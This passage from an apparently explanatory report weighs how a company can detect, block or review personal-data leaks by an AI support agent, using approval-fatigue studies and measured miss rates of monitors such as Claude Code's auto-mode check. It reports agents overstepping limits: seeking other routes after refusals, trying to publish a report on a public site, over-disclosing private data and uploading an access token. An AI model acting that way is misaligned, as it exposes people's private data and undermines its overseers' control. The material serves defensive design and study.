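The largest figure in the table is unlikely, since somebody would soon notice if every ticket contained a stranger's details. The column for five tickets a day is more realistic, because support staff might treat each case as an isolated slip. At that rate, more than 900 people could be affected after six months.

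### Evidence held by the recipient

The company's records end when the ticketing service accepts the comment. After that, usually only the service has a record of who read the text and where else it went. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and other systems, which can remove the information about how the agent produced it. When several vendors are involved, each may have only part of the record. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, examined agent activity from outside and could not rule out access to sensitive data because records were missing.

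The company can ask the recipient for evidence, but each kind has limits.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Which accounts opened ticket 58213 and when | Whether a reader copied the text or told anyone |
| Contract | What the recipient agreed to do with the data | Whether it did so |
| Independent audit report | Whether the recipient's general controls worked when the auditor tested them | What happened to this comment |
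| Deletion certificate | That the recipient states it deleted certain data by a certain date | That no other copy exists |

The access log is the most useful of these. If it shows that only two support employees opened the ticket before the reviewer deleted the comment, the company can reasonably judge the risk to be low. But it must first check that the service records every view of a ticket, including views by the service's own staff, because many logs record only changes. It should also request the log quickly, since the service deletes old logs too.

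The GDPR also requires the company's contract with a processor to let the company audit the processor, and to oblige the processor to delete or return personal data when the service ends unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The company can add a ban on training models with its data and a deadline for handing over access logs. The law firm Holding Redlich says that before staff put personal information into an AI tool, their organisation should know where the tool stores it, who can access it, and whether the provider keeps it or uses it for training. The organisation can settle these questions more easily before signing the contract than after a leak.

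A deletion certificate is a signed statement, so it shows who is responsible if the statement proves false. It is more useful if it lists the deleted comment, the backups and their expiry dates, any notification emails, and the subcontractors who received a copy. Even an honest signer can only vouch for the copies they know about.

These forms of evidence are weakest for the most serious exposures. The company has a contract with the ticketing service, but customer 1041 never agreed to keep an access log. If the agent posts a payment history on a public website, the site may provide the number of downloads but not the names of the people who downloaded it.

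### Blocking a transfer

Checking a transfer before it is sent can prevent a disclosure that later review could only detect. The company can block suspicious transfers automatically, hold them until a person approves them, or limit what the agent may read. Each of these measures has drawbacks that review avoids.

Automatic blocking is fast but sometimes stops legitimate work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks potentially risky tool calls before the harness runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from its staff. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.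 In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

At the same false-alarm rate, 16 of the support agent's 4,000 daily tool calls would be wrongly refused. Often the agent only has to try again, because it receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way. But the PixelLeak agents also came to publish their screenshots by looking for another way, so the harness asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

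Blocking can stop an agent from sending data to a third party when its intended route fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A check blocked the upload, and the agent asked the user what to do.

Blocking also depends on good records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent fills a file with raw invoice rows, then asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history shows the problem.

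With one agent, the monitor reduced the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without the monitor, and each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. When part of the event record was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain action, the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks. Gaps in a log therefore lead the monitor to block harmless actions before anything is sent, and they also make later investigations less certain.

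### Holding a transfer for approval

Three experiments suggest that people who have to approve each transfer often fail to catch mistakes that software misses, although in principle they could. In each experiment, participants decided whether to allow an agent's proposed actions, some of which were harmful or outside the task.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
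|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan (2026), 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people with an ordinary prompt | Half | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 40 people with fuller evidence | Half | 68–76% | 13–14% |

The rarity of bad requests may explain why people refused far fewer of them in some experiments than in others, although the experiments also differed in many other ways. In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real bad requests are also rare, so the support agent's reviewers would probably perform more like these testers than like volunteers who faced a bad request every other time. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have had less reason to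 be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, although most of those commands are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear.

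Standing rules reduce the number of prompts but don't necessarily improve decisions. In the same experiment, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had another group write rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

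Better prompts seem to help. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 33% when they also had the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24% when the screen connected the relevant events for them. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the fuller ones.

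At those speeds, approving all 2,000 of the support agent's daily posts would take about nine hours with an ordinary prompt and at least 18 hours with fuller evidence. A customer who wrote in the evening might also wait until morning for a reply. The company therefore can't practically hold every post for approval, but it could hold a small number of sensitive ones.

### Limiting what the agent may read

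Limiting what the agent reads also keeps unnecessary data from the model provider, which a check on the final comment cannot do. However, the agent may then lack information it needs.

Instructions alone only weakly limit what agents do with private data, as the *PrivacyPeek* tests of surplus reading showed. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on forms that asked for a detail the user had not supplied but the agent could find elsewhere in the user's files or accounts. While looking for it, the agents came across other private data and put some of it in the form. When instructed to use only authorised sources, they still disclosed too much in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of all tasks. Checking each field just before submission removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without reducing the completion rate further. Such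 a check requires a record of which fields the task needs, which is easier to provide for a few prepared forms than for any website an agent might visit.

Technical limits are more reliable, but they can be too strict. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions each task at an invented company needed. Combined with limits for each department, the predictions removed 84.4% of the unnecessary exposure, weighted by severity, that would result from giving every agent every permission. Department limits alone removed 27.9%. However, the 84.4% includes permissions that the system should not have removed. 21% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, or 11% when a larger model made the predictions. No setting met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, which was fewer than 10%.

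The support agent is an easier case because it does the same job on every ticket. Restricting its billing lookup to the ticket holder's customer number would add no delay and block very little legitimate work.

### What review adds

Checks made before data is sent catch only the problems somebody anticipated. A company that never considered agents hosting screenshots in a second repository would have no rule against it, but a person reviewing past uploads could still recognise the mistake. Reviewers can also use evidence that did not exist when the agent acted, such as a customer's complaint or the ticketing service's access log.

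A company also learns from review what its other checks miss. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If nobody had examined past sessions, the company could have tested its check only on invented attacks, where the measured miss rate was a third as high. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agents' mistakes, including a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

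A false alarm is less disruptive after the event than before it, because the customer already has an answer by the time a reviewer spends ten minutes on a harmless summary. The company can therefore investigate signals too unreliable to justify blocking a post.

Although review cannot reverse the first disclosure, it can prevent later ones. If a fault affected every ticket, finding it after 25 hours instead of 14 days would prevent the disclosure of about 26,000 of the 28,000 tickets. The investigation also produces the facts the company needs to notify the authority within 72 hours, and a precise list of affected customers can save it from having to warn everyone.

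The company can then use what it has learned to choose a check for each kind of data. Mistakes about payment amounts are easier to correct, so review may be enough for those. Health information cannot be replaced, so the company could hold any comment that mentions it until a person approves it. If one post in 100 were held, a person would have 20 to approve each day, which would take about 11 minutes at the faster pace that Hossain and colleagues measured with fuller evidence.
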